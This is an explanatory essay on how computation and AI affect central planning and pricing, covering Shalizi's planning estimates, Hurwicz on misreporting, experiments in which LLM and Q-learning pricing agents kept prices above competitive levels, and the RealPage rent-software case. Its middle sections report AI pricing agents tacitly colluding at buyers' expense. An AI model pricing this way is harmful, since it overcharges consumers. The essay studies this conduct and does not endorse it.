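Multiplying both by six and dividing by v shows that she has more reason to make an effort under central ownership if λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so central ownership produces more in total whenever λ exceeds this threshold. If a manager could achieve a fifth of the gain alone, for example, the threshold would be 1.6. Central ownership can also produce more when λ is below the threshold, because a large enough improvement in headquarters' own investment can outweigh weaker effort by the managers.

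Now suppose the manager can't pass on what she knows, and her café is useless without it. If headquarters bargains with her alone, owning the second café adds nothing, because the other manager's knowledge is missing. The λ disappears from the first expression, leaving (1/6)v, while the second still includes (1/2)αv. Headquarters' incentives are the same either way, so local ownership is better, however valuable coordination would have been.

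AI can turn some of this knowledge into data. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that a retailer's head office can now learn from sales records about surplus stock or a customer's loyalty to peppermint ice cream, which once only a local shopkeeper might have known. Once the knowledge can move with the café, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again. Headquarters can also share what it knows with local managers, which may make it practical to leave more decisions to them.

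Headquarters also needs the capacity to use the data. If there are N similar cafés and it can process information about only K of them, the condition becomes:

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafés and α at 0.2, λ must exceed about 12 to favour centralisation if headquarters can handle ten cafés, but only about 1.2 if it can handle all 100. AI that expands this capacity therefore strengthens the case for centralisation even if it collects no new knowledge.

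The model compares owners, but an added control layer leaves ownership unchanged. A franchisee who owns her café but follows the chain's ordering software falls between the two cases. The chain may gain much of the benefit of coordination without buying the café. She keeps her legal claim to it but may lose the ability to run it independently. The model does not establish how large λ and α are in any real business, so it cannot show how far centralisation should go.

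As early evidence, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe two retailers. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies stores received instructions from a system on when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out samples. Co-founder Debbi Fields said, "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level." Walmart connected its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and by 1991 a system was generating replenishment orders for each store. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also report that the four largest US retailers' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%, and that firms investing heavily in information technology have grown larger. The company histories are more direct evidence because they show decisions moving from stores to headquarters, whereas a growing firm may still leave many decisions to local managers. Most of this growth also came before today's AI.

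They expect several things to keep some decisions local. One is people's advantage in reading a face or handling a rare case, though they think AI will erode it. Messages also take time to travel, which matters for a trading program working in microseconds or a rover on Mars. Even AI agents may need the authority to act on their own when something unforeseen happens. Competition law, privacy rules and professional licensing can also prevent centralisation. People may also want a human judge or therapist, a preference that better technology does not directly affect.

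### How long would a plan take to compute?

Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, estimated the time needed to compute a Kantorovich-style plan for the Soviet economy. In 1983 the country had about 12 million distinct products. Commercial software in 2012 could solve a problem with that many variables in a few minutes, and Shalizi generously assumed one second. But the plan must also track where goods are, since a coat in Moscow doesn't meet demand in Smolensk, so it needs a separate variable for each product in each place. A thousand places would mean 12 billion variables. The guaranteed running time of the best methods he knew grew roughly as the number of variables to the power 3.5, so a thousand times as many variables would take about 30 billion times as long, or about a thousand years. Computing only the shadow prices, at which firms would then trade,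 would take just as long with any method then known.

Faster computation is a good answer to this objection. The optimisation expert Martin Grötschel observed that one standard production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003, thanks to better computers and better algorithms. Another improvement of that size would reduce Shalizi's thousand years to about 12 minutes. A more detailed plan, with a date for every delivery, would take longer. But Shalizi (2012), in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, agreed that this is a difficulty of scale rather than principle. He thought such planning entirely possible when the problem is limited, the data are good and the objective is clear. Restocking one retailer's stores fits those conditions much better than planning the Soviet economy did.

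Fixed costs are a harder problem. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and a runway however little it carries, so a planner cannot halve the cost by halving the load. Shalizi points out that no general-purpose method solves large problems of this sort quickly, although particular ones may be easy. Markets also handle fixed costs poorly, because high fixed costs tend to produce monopolies.

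### Knowledge that comes from trading

Even unlimited computing power would leave the planner with only the data it started with. *Privacy, Autonomy, and the Dissolution of Markets* quotes Hayek's later argument that the lowest cost of making something is one of the things competition discovers, rather than a given fact. Suppose the sorbet maker finds a recipe that needs two crates instead of three. The best plan then becomes two batches of each product, worth 14 instead of 13. Someone had to have a reason to try the new recipe, because no solver could have found that improvement in the original problem, which stated that sorbet takes three crates.

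Software can do some of these experiments. It can simulate a production method, propose a recipe for a kitchen to test, or change a price and record what sells. Faster computation speeds up the discovery of facts about machines and materials, and a planner could use it just as well as a competitor could. What people want is harder to discover without letting them choose. Shoppers may not know whether they would pay for a strawberry tart until they see one with a price on it.

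Platforms try to infer people's preferences from data. *Privacy, Autonomy, and the Dissolution of Markets* describes a scenario by Eric Posner and Glen Weyl in which a planning machine studies people's phones, films and searches, works out which car would suit each person and delivers it. This might work well at first, since the machine could learn from decades of purchases. But if it chose everything, there would be no new evidence of what people prefer when they have to give something up. Ratings would show whether someone liked the car, but not what they would have sacrificed to get it.

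### Why people misreport

People also have reasons to give a planner false data. Suppose the kitchen manager reports 3 hours instead of 4, to keep one in reserve. The planner's computer then plans for 3 hours and orders 1.5 batches of each product, worth 10.5. Hiding the hour reduces the plan's value by 2.5, which is the hour's shadow price. Shalizi knew of no good mathematical way to deal with lies of this kind, and a faster computer would not help because it would use the same false data.

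The economist Leonid Hurwicz brought the problem into economic theory by asking which rules would make honest reporting serve each participant's own interest, a property he called incentive compatibility. One possible rule is to pay the kitchen's owner the shadow price for every hour offered. Under this rule, an owner with 4 hours earns the most by reporting them all, but an owner with 2.5 hours can earn more by underreporting. Reporting all 2.5 hours earns 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25. If the owner reports only 1.9, time becomes so scarce that the kitchen makes only sorbet, the shadow price of an hour rises to 4, and the owner earns 7.6. The value of the kitchen's output falls from 9.25 to 7.6.

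An owner in an ordinary market could gain in the same way by withholding hours, so prices don't remove the incentive to mislead. Competition reduces it, because an owner with many rivals has little effect on the price. In 1972 Hurwicz showed that even when a few people simply exchange goods, no rule can always produce an efficient result, leave everyone at least as well off as before, and make honesty everyone's best policy.

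A planner can sometimes measure instead of asking. For example, a sensor could show that the kitchen is empty for an hour each afternoon. *Privacy, Autonomy, and the Dissolution of Markets* argues that platforms already get around the problem through surveillance, and that the hard task for any planned alternative is to obtain good information without markets or extreme surveillance. But a sensor cannot record an improvement a manager has thought of and kept quiet about. Replacing the manager with an AI agent would not help if the company rewarded the agent for its own department's results.

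### Who chooses the objective?

A solver also needs an objective to maximise. The kitchen problem valued jam at 3 and sorbet at 4. If a planner values jam at only 1, the best plan is two batches of sorbet and no jam. Two hours of kitchen time then go unused, so the shadow price of an hour falls from 2.5 to zero. Shadow prices therefore depend on the weights that somebody chose for the finished goods, although Kantorovich called his "objectively determined valuations".

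A company can use profit as its objective, but Shalizi argues that a whole economy cannot, because profits are claims on goods that other people produce, and an economy gains nothing by maximising its claims on itself. Kantorovich sometimes avoided the problem by fixing the proportions of goods, such as three diapers to every towel, and making as many sets as possible, but somebody still had to choose the proportions. Although citizens could vote on a summary of the plan, the officials who filled in the details would still have to decide between one person's wants and another's millions of times.

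Markets deal with the disagreement by giving more weight to people with more money. McAllester suggests that market prices would reflect human values better if everyone had the same basic income, and Shalizi also thinks markets work best when money is distributed fairly equally. Faster computation can show what each set of weights would lead to, which might better inform the argument, but it can't determine which set is right.

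### Coordination without markets

Morozov (2019), in *The Calculation Debate in the Age of Big Data*, thinks the debate has considered too few alternatives. On his reading of Hayek, prices can coordinate people while conveying so little information because the rest of capitalism supplies much of the knowledge they need. Everyone knows that firms seek profit, so they can roughly predict how firms will respond when a price changes. Reputation, advertising and the press spread other kinds of knowledge before any sale takes place. A computer that only calculated the right prices would not reproduce these other sources of knowledge.

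Morozov argues that societies need not rely on competition, because people also discover things as parents, students and citizens. Competition can also hide knowledge, as when a company patents an invention or pays for misleading research. He proposes using digital platforms to match people who have a problem with others who can solve it, as hackathons already do on a small scale. Systems that match organ donors with patients also allocate scarce organs without using prices. Morozov acknowledges that such matching gets harder as more people take part and their preferences become less clear.

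For the economy as a whole, he favours a design by the economist Daniel Saros. Before each production cycle, consumers would rank the products they want and state how many they need in a General Catalogue, a public cross between Amazon and Google. They would receive a basic income, plus bonuses for sticking to their predictions and for buying less than average. Worker councils would list their products in the catalogue, use the consumers' requests to plan production, and order their own supplies through it. The councils would still set prices, but mainly to clear their stock, because their pay would not depend on sales.

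The bonuses are Saros's answer to misreporting. *Privacy, Autonomy, and the Dissolution of Markets* objects that they bring back the market incentives the catalogue was supposed to replace, because people would report accurately only for personal gain. That is a fair objection to calling the system a non-market, but not a reason to think it would fail. It is less certain that councils would look for cheaper methods when lower costs did not raise their pay. Customers' ratings would affect workers' bonuses, but this would reward a better product more clearly than a cheaper process.

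Morozov points out that Amazon already does some of what the catalogue would do. It learns about future demand by offering lower prices to customers who subscribe to regular deliveries, and it finds gaps in the market by studying searches and rival sellers' offers. Only Amazon can plan with all that information, but Morozov wants every producer to have access to it.

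## Separate pricing algorithms and prices above the competitive level

In the strawberry market described earlier, a single program set the price for everyone. Shops normally set their own prices, and some use a pricing agent, a program that chooses a seller's prices without anyone approving each one. When rivals do this, their agents can keep prices above the competitive level, even if neither the firms nor the programs exchange messages. Economists call this tacit collusion. It may be lawful even though buyers pay more, because competition law generally prohibits collusion only when there is an agreement.

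### Why a shop might not undercut its rival

Suppose two shops sell similar strawberries, which cost them 2 dollars a crate. A shop that charges p while its rival charges q sells 12 − 2p + q crates a day, so its daily profit is:

(p − 2)(12 − 2p + q)

If the rival charges q, the shop earns the most that day by charging p = 4 + q/4. If both shops follow this formula, their prices settle at 16/3, or about 5.33 dollars. This is the competitive price, at which neither shop can earn more in a single round by changing only its own price. Any price held above it is supracompetitive. A common price of 7 dollars would maximise the shops' joint profit.

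| Shop's price | Rival's price | Shop's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.33 | 5.33 | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| 7 | 7 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 5.33 | 7 | 27.8 | 16.7 |

Both shops make more profit when they charge 7 than when they charge 5.33, but either could make even more by cutting its price while the other stays at 7. If they competed for only one day, each would have a reason to cut.

Now suppose they compete every day, and each charges 7 until it sees a cut, after which it charges 5.33 for good. A shop that cuts to 5.33 gains 2.8 today and gives up 2.8 on every later day. How much those later losses matter depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the value today of one dollar of profit in the next round. Together the losses are worth:

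2.8 × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = 2.8 × δ/(1 − δ)

This is at least 2.8 when δ is 0.5 or more. Holding the price at 7 therefore pays if a shop values the next round's profit at half or more of this round's. (The most profitable cut is to 5.75, which earns 28.1 for a day and raises the threshold for δ to 0.53.) A lower price is easier to hold. At 6 dollars, δ needs to be only about 0.2.

A shop that changes its prices daily values tomorrow's profit almost as much as today's, so impatience rarely prevents high prices. It is harder to keep prices high, however, if a rival may not notice a cut. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) derive the minimum discount factor δ needed to sustain high prices when a rival detects a cut only with probability ρ. In this example, the minimum is 1/(1 + ρ), which is 0.67 if the rival notices half of all cuts and 0.91 if it notices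 one in ten. Software that checks competitors' prices all day makes cuts easier to detect, and so makes high prices easier to maintain.

Any price from the competitive level up to 7 can last. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) point out in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that the theory does not predict which of these prices a particular program will reach. Researchers have to find that out by experiment.

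### Raising prices by moving first

Prices can also rise without any threat of punishment. Suppose one shop changes its price once a week, while the other responds within minutes with whatever price earns it the most that day. The slow shop knows that if it charges p, its rival will charge 4 + p/4, so it does best at 5.57 dollars, and the fast shop replies with 5.39. Both prices are above the competitive price of 5.33. Under this form of price leadership, the leader (the slow shop) earns 22.3 a day and the follower 23.0, compared with 22.2 each at the competitive price.

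### Programs that learn by trial and error

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, set copies of a learning program against each other in a simulated market. The program used Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates. For every pair of prices the sellers might have charged in the last round, the table lists each price the program could charge next and the total profit it expects to follow. In the version that Keppo and colleagues rebuilt, the program corrects one entry after each round:

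new entry = 0.85 × old entry + 0.15 × (this round's profit + 0.95 × best entry for the new pair of prices)

Suppose both strawberry shops charge 7 and the program's entry for cutting to 5.33 is 490. It tries the cut and earns 27.8. If the rival tends to retaliate, the best entry for the new pair of prices will be low, say 450. The corrected entry is 0.85 × 490 + 0.15 × (27.8 + 0.95 × 450), or about 484.8, so the entry for cutting falls even though the cut made money that day. The program also tries many prices at random early in training, and does so less often as training continues.

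Later researchers have reused the market that Calvano and colleagues designed. Two sellers offer slightly different products that each cost 1 to make, and some buyers purchase nothing if prices are high. The competitive price is about 1.47, and the price that maximizes the sellers' joint profit is about 1.93. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Q-learners reached prices above the competitive level, punished a rival's price cut and then returned to the high price. Nobody had programmed this strategy, which looks very much like the one in the strawberry example.

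Whether the programs really coordinate is disputed. Lee cites work showing that high prices can result from too little experimentation or from the form of the learning rule. The outcome also depends on whether a program learns only from the price it charged or also works out what other prices would have earned.

Bichler and colleagues tested seven other learning programs in a market where the seller with the lowest price gets every sale. After ten million rounds, prices were at the competitive level in 20 of the 21 pairings that did not include an algorithm called UCB, and in five of the seven that did. Pairs that learned only from their own profits took between 100,000 and ten million rounds to reach that level. At one price change an hour, even 100,000 rounds would take more than 11 years, so buyers might never see competitive prices.

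Theory explains part of this. A program has "no regret" if, in the long run, it earns about as much per round as the best single price would have earned against the same rivals. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) treats this as a minimal standard of rationality. Meeting it does not guarantee competitive prices, even in the harsh market. A stricter standard also requires that the program could not have earned more by replacing any one of its prices with another every time it used that price. Two programs that meet the stricter standard end up with a profit margin of no more than one price step.

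### Language models as pricing agents

An LLM can start setting prices without any of this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer ran the first experiments on LLM collusion in pricing by putting GPT-4 in Calvano and colleagues' market. Garra (2026) describes the design in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*. Each agent received up to 100 past rounds of prices, along with its own sales and profits, and could write notes for later rounds. It was not given the demand formula and could not communicate with its rival. The experiments included 21 runs of 300 rounds for each of two prompts.

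Both prompts included an instruction to seek the highest long-run profit. One also included a warning not to undermine profitability, and the other a note that pricing below a competitor would increase the quantity sold. Prices ended up above the competitive level with both prompts, but they were considerably higher with the warning and sometimes exceeded the joint-profit price.

The agents' notes often mentioned avoiding price wars. To test whether this concern affected their prices, Fish and colleagues reset finished runs to an earlier round, replaced an agent's notes with text expressing worry about a price war, and ran the market again. Prices rose, which is stronger evidence than the notes alone because a model's stated reasons may have little to do with what it does.

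Garra repeated the main experiment with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1. The first prompt again produced higher prices, and 76% of its runs ended above the competitive level. Only 29% of runs with the second prompt did, and their average price was below the competitive level. Results for one model and one prompt are therefore a poor guide to how LLMs price in general.

### Sellers that differ from one another

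The sellers in these experiments were nearly identical, which is unlikely in a real market. Keppo and colleagues varied the sellers, using agents built on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open model. They told patient agents to use a discount factor of 0.95 and short-sighted agents to use zero. They ran each combination ten times, ending a run once all prices had stayed within 5% of one another for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds.

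| Sellers | Average final price | Above 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two short-sighted | 1.47 | 0% |
| Two patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient, only one sees its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Two patient, one using a smaller model | 1.78 | 21% |
| Three patient | 2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient | 1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient | 1.51 | 3% |

Unequal patience and unequal data both lowered prices, as the theory predicts. But the threat of future losses cannot deter a seller that cares only about today, so something else must explain the remaining 10%. Price leadership is a good candidate. In this market, if the short-sighted seller always replies with the price that earns it the most in that round, the patient seller earns the most by charging about 1.64, and the reply is about 1.55. The average of those prices is 8% above the competitive level. In a typical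 run, the patient agent charged 1.65 and the short-sighted one 1.60.

The percentages for three or more sellers are too low, because Keppo and colleagues compared every price with the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as sellers join the market, to about 1.37 with three, 1.33 with four and 1.31 with five. Measured against these, prices were about 46% too high with three sellers, 23% with four and 15% with five, although the five sellers' prices never converged. The three-seller average of 2.00 is exactly the price that maximizes the three sellers' joint profit, but a language model might also choose 2.00 because it is a round number.

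Keppo and colleagues also paired an LLM with a Q-learner and found that prices never settled. They conclude that mixing types of algorithm breaks up collusion, which is true if collusion means a stable agreement on price. The benefit to buyers is less clear, because final prices were still 8% above the competitive level when the Q-learner kept learning, though only 2% above it when the Q-learner had stopped learning.

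Differences between sellers protected buyers much less when the agents used GPT-5-mini, a more capable model. Two patient agents priced 57% above the competitive level, compared with 36% when the agents differed in patience and 42% when they differed in data. Each figure comes from five runs. An instruction to avoid collusion brought prices close to cost in three of the four pairings tested. When Garra gave DeepSeek-V3.1 a similar warning, supracompetitive pricing fell but did not disappear, so firms and regulators cannot assume that an instruction that works on one model will work as well on another.

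Lee tested mixtures of commercial models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash, with little or no reasoning switched on. Four sellers competed for 200 rounds, and each mixture had 20 runs. The competitive price was 1.33 and the joint-profit price was 2.05. Lee measured the share of the extra profit available from joint pricing that the sellers captured.

| Four sellers | Share of extra profit | Average price |
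|---|---|---|
| All Claude | 79% | 1.91 |
| All Gemini | 72% | 2.29 |
| All DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 |
| All GPT | −15% | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 |

Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50. Prices fell for about 30 rounds and then mostly stopped moving, so markets with a high opening price tended to settle high. Only the market with one of each model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. None of the two-model mixtures had a statistically significant effect once Lee corrected for the number of tests.

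High prices can result from sellers failing to look for more profitable ones. The figure for GPT is negative because its sellers drifted to prices so high that they drove customers away, hurting buyers and sellers alike, not because they competed hard. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, prices got stuck at 3.00, where each seller earned less than half the competitive profit, even though the agents described the arrangement in their notes as stable and cooperative.

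The agents were also easy to exploit. After the first 30 rounds, a Gemini agent responded to a new undercut by lowering its own price only 22% of the time, and a Claude agent 18%. When Gemini shared a market with DeepSeek, the DeepSeek sellers charged about six cents less and earned more, like the following shop in the strawberry example. By Lee's calculation, a seller that cut its price to 1.50 while the other three stayed at the joint-profit price would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34, and a more aggressive rival might well have done so. In one of Bichler and colleagues' runs, a conventional learning program priced just below an LLM's high price and took 71% of the combined profit. After about 200 rounds, the LLM abandoned its high price and both prices fell.

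### What an agent can see

The same model can price high or competitively depending on how a firm sets it up. Bichler and colleagues tested two kinds of agent, both built on Gemini 3 Flash, in the market where the cheapest seller gets every sale. One saw a record of the last 100 rounds, including its rival's prices, and posted a new price every round. The other saw only a summary of how its own prices had performed, and every 25 or 50 rounds it assigned a probability to each of 21 possible prices. A program then drew its prices at random using those probabilities.

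Economists measure buyers' gain as the difference between what goods are worth to them and what they pay. In this market, competition could give buyers the whole difference between the goods' worth and their cost. Buyers got 15% of that amount when two agents with full records competed, and 95% when both agents worked from summaries.

The two kinds of agent differed in several ways, so Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time in Calvano and colleagues' market. Asking the agent for probabilities instead of a single price left prices near the joint-profit level. Hiding the rival's prices roughly halved the amount by which prices exceeded the competitive level, as did replacing the record with a summary. Doing both lowered it further. The information the agent received clearly mattered more than the form of its answer, but the sizes of these effects are uncertain because each version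 had five runs and results varied widely between them.

Hiding prices does not always protect buyers. In one run, an agent that could not see its rival's prices learned from its own sales that high prices were still profitable, and it raised its own price after its rival did. The market price averaged 0.26 over the last 100 rounds, in a market where cost was 0.10 and buyers would pay at most 0.36. When both agents could see prices, the average was almost exactly 0.36. Adding sellers did not always keep prices down either. In another single run, four agents with full records all charged 0.36 from round 74 onwards.

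LLM agents can raise prices even against a rival that cannot plan. Bichler and colleagues paired an LLM agent with a simple pricing rule that raised its price by one step after a sale and lowered it after a round without a sale. The LLM matched the rule's price from the third round, so both kept making sales and the rule kept raising its price. Both prices reached the maximum in round 21 and stayed there.

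A firm might also adopt an LLM agent because it competes well, even if it never helps to keep prices high. Against four conventional learning programs, the agent that worked from summaries earned 71% to 72% of the combined profit over 2,000 rounds, mostly by undercutting them. Buyers did fairly well in these markets, keeping 72% to 84% of the possible gain. The result could be quite different once rival firms also adopted LLM agents.

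### Pricing dashboards used by people

Many online sellers use simpler software called a repricer, which follows if-then rules that the seller chooses on a dashboard. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) tested how the dashboard's design affects prices. Their results cover 966 participants, who competed in fixed pairs and were paid partly according to their profits. Each participant chose a starting price and rules for what to do after winning or losing a sale. The rules then set prices in a 50-round game, and participants could revise them before each of four more games.

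Prices ran from 2 to 10, goods cost nothing to make, and the cheaper seller made the only sale in each round. If prices were equal, a coin toss decided. The competitive price was 2, but pairs with a plain dashboard averaged 3.43. Other participants had some extra help:

| Help on the dashboard | Change in average price |
|---|---|
| A chatbot giving neutral advice | +0.09 (not significant) |
| A warning about price wars | +0.70 |
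| The warning and a chatbot that supported it | +0.72 |
| The warning and a menu of three ready-made rules | +0.83 |
| A warning recommending tit-for-tat, with a button to select it | +1.85 |

Tit-for-tat keeps its price after winning a sale and matches the rival's price after losing one. Suppose both sellers use it and start at 10, so each expects to earn 5 a round. If one cuts to 9, it earns 9 that round, a gain of 4. The other then matches, and each expects only 4.5 a round from then on, which cancels the gain after eight rounds. The button made it easy for both sellers to choose this rule, though only 40% of the rules in that group were of this type.

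Part of the price increase remained when only one seller had seen the message. Hillenbrand and colleagues took the rules from the first game and recalculated the results against opponents who had used the plain dashboard. Rules written after the warning still raised the average price by 0.33, and rules from the tit-for-tat group raised it by 0.63. The smaller effects suggest that pairs gained from receiving the same advice, which matters when competitors buy their software from one supplier.

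When LLMs wrote the rules, prices depended heavily on the models' reasoning ability. Llama 3.3, which has no built-in reasoning mode, produced lower prices than people with the plain dashboard. In mixed pairs where both models had reasoning switched on, the average price was 5.20, close to the human result with the tit-for-tat button. These models mostly chose tit-for-tat with a high starting price. That rule responds to every price cut, whereas Lee's agents often ignored undercutting. More capable models may therefore be both harder to exploit and better at keeping prices up.

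### Evidence from real markets

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, which Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. According to Lee's summary, where two stations competed locally, profit margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. This pattern fits weaker competition better than improved demand forecasting, which should have helped a lone adopter too.

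Assad and colleagues did not know which stations had adopted the software, so they inferred it from abrupt changes in pricing behaviour, such as how often a station changed its prices and how quickly it responded to a rival. A new manager or company policy could cause similar changes, so the method probably misclassifies some stations. Random misclassification would usually make a real effect look smaller. A more serious error would occur if a local event had led both stations to change how they set prices and had also raised their margins. To reduce this risk, Assad and colleagues used adoption across a brand to predict adoption at its individual stations. The problem could remain if a brand changed its pricing policy in another way when it adopted the software.

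Other studies that Lee cites point in the same direction but suggest different mechanisms. Musolff found repricing patterns on Amazon consistent with tacit collusion. Brown and MacKay found that prices can rise for all sellers when only some of them adopt faster pricing technology. This contrasts with the German result, but price leadership could explain it, as when the slow strawberry shop raised its price because it expected a fast reply.

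Petrol stations are unusually similar to the simulated markets. They have few local rivals, sell nearly identical products and display their prices. A supermarket sells thousands of products, runs promotions and often changes its prices only weekly. Bichler and colleagues list other things their simulations leave out, including stock levels, differences between customers, the effort of searching for a better price, and sellers changing prices at different times. Demand in the experiments also stayed constant. In a real market it varies, so a shop that loses sales may not know whether a rival has cut its price or demand has fallen. That should make high prices harder to sustain, unless the shop can see its rival's prices. High profits may also attract new sellers, whereas the number of sellers in each experiment was fixed.

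There is little field evidence about LLM pricing agents. Keppo and colleagues think the agents have been in use too briefly to have produced much public data. In some products for merchants, according to Bichler and colleagues, the agent only prepares a price change, and an operator decides whether to approve it. The German data come from older software, and they do not show whether neighbouring stations used different programs or the same one.

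## One pricing system shared by competing firms

In many US cities, competing landlords use software from RealPage, a Texas company, that recommends a rent for each type of apartment every day. Separate pricing agents can keep prices high only if each has some reason not to undercut the others, but a shared program can keep them high without such a reason. In the two-shop strawberry market, a single program setting both prices would charge 7 dollars at both shops from the first day if its objective was their joint profit, but 5.33 dollars if its objective was each shop's own profit. Much of the dispute over RealPage is about which of these two programs its software resembles.

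The US Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and later added six landlords. Their amended complaint, reprinted in the Justice Department's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), describes the software in detail. RealPage settled before trial and admitted nothing, so these details remain allegations.

### From landlords' records to a recommended rent

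The complaint mainly concerns two related programs, YieldStar and its successor, AI Revenue Management (AIRM). Every night, landlords using either program supplied each apartment's rent after discounts, the length and status of its lease, and the number of people who had visited the property or applied. Public listings show asking rents but nothing about renewals. RealPage also drew on records from landlords who used only its other products, such as its property management software. It had data on over 16 million apartments, although it priced only about 3 million with the two programs. A landlord could therefore help RealPage set rival landlords' rents without taking any pricing advice.

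The programs turned these records into a rent in five steps:

1. They chose nearby buildings with similar apartments and rents, and used those buildings' signed leases to calculate a lowest and a highest market rent.
2. They forecast how many leases the landlord's own building would sign, and compared this with its target.
3. They recommended a change if leasing was off target, or if competitors' rents had moved.
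4. They estimated how many leases the building would gain or lose at each rent, partly from competitors' records, to decide the size of the change.
5. Once the property manager had entered a rent for a group of similar apartments, they adjusted it for each apartment's view, time spent vacant and lease length.

The last step could raise rents even if the manager had rejected the recommendation. The program raised the price of a twelve-month lease if many apartments were due to become vacant in twelve months, to steer renters towards eleven or thirteen months instead. RealPage strongly recommended a setting that also factored in when competitors' leases would end.

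A third product, Lease Rent Options (LRO), which RealPage bought in 2017, relied mainly on information about competitors that its users typed in.

### Refusing a recommendation

RealPage answers that landlords could always refuse its recommendations, which it says "may be followed, modified, or ignored" (quoted in Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026, *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*).

The Justice Department alleges that RealPage made its price recommendations harder to reject than to accept. A property manager could accept all the morning's recommendations at once, but had to reject them one at a time and give a business reason for each. The reasons went to a RealPage pricing adviser, and if the adviser disagreed, the manager's supervisor had to settle the matter.

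Landlords could also have the software accept recommendations automatically. By default, it accepted changes of up to 3% a day and 8% a week. RealPage trained its advisers to persuade reluctant landlords to turn this feature on with a limit of 0%, which meant it accepted no changes. The advisers then only had to persuade them to raise the limit.

These procedures weakened the property manager's override more than the landlord's, because someone at the landlord's company still made the final decision. One client valued the system because it stopped property managers from acting on emotion. An owner who suspects the staff of renting apartments too cheaply might want such a check even if no competitor used the software.

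### Features that limited rent cuts

The complaint also describes four features that favoured higher rents:

- **Hard floor:** The programs never recommended less than the lowest market rent, but they could recommend more than the highest.
- **Revenue protection:** When demand was too weak to meet the leasing target, the programs reduced the target instead of cutting the rent far enough to meet it.
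- **Sold-out mode:** Once a group of apartments reached its target, the programs recommended the highest rent that competitors charged. Before a change in 2022, they had used 95% of the highest rent the building itself had recently achieved.
- **Governor:** If the best rent for the day would bring in more revenue than the day before, the programs recommended it. If it would bring in less, they recommended the recent average rent instead.

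In feedback control terms, the gain was larger for rent increases than for cuts. Revenue protection is weak evidence of coordination on its own, because a landlord acting alone can also earn more by leaving some apartments empty. The hard floor is more suspicious, because a landlord with many empty apartments may well want to charge less than every competitor, and the floor ruled out that recommendation.

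### What happened to rents

RealPage also argues that its software lowers rents, and Calder-Wang and Kim found good evidence that it sometimes does. They used press releases, industry surveys and social media to identify which management companies had adopted pricing software, then matched this with annual rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019 in 50 metropolitan areas. Buildings with the software had lower rents and higher occupancy than similar buildings without it during the recession of 2008 to 2010, but higher rents and lower occupancy during the recovery.

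Landlords who merely respond faster to demand would produce the same pattern, so Calder-Wang and Kim also compared neighbourhoods. Where more of the neighbouring buildings used the same program, its users charged higher rents and had lower occupancy. The share of neighbouring buildings using the rival program made no significant difference. If faster responses were the whole explanation, rents and occupancy should rise or fall together as more buildings adopt the software. Unobserved differences in costs could also produce the higher rents and lower occupancy.

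To deal with that problem, they estimated a model of renters' choices in ten cities and tested whether rents fitted better with each owner maximising its own profit or with all users of a program maximising their joint profit. Up to 2017, joint profit maximisation fitted better for both YieldStar and LRO, with test statistics of 2.93 and 2.67 (the usual threshold is 1.96). They found no significant evidence of coordination between the two programs' users. For 2018 and 2019, after RealPage had bought LRO, the test of full coordination among all users was inconclusive.

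Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination added about $25 a month to the rent of each affected apartment in 2019. Across 4.2 million apartments, that comes to about $1.26 billion a year. (They give $1.5 billion, which is more than their own figures imply.)

White House economists had published a higher estimate. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) put the cost at $70 a month, or 4% of rent, and $3.8 billion in 2023. The calculation depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage of renters lost when rent rises by 1%. The most profitable markup, as a share of the rent, is 1 divided by the elasticity. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) uses an elasticity of 4.79 for a single building and 1.93 for the whole market, and assumes that a group of coordinated buildings falls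 between them in proportion to its size. If a quarter of a city's apartments follow one program, for example, their elasticity is:

4.79 − 0.25 × (4.79 − 1.93) ≈ 4.08

The markup then rises from 20.9% of the rent to 24.5%, an increase of a little under 4% of the rent.

This method assumes that landlords coordinated, whereas Calder-Wang and Kim tested for coordination using data on individual buildings, so their $25 is the better estimate. Both figures leave out any rent increase at buildings without the software, whose owners can charge more when their competitors do. Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol argue in PYMNTS that the effect could be small because coordination adds little profit when most apartments are full. Competitors then have little room for renters who leave an expensive building.

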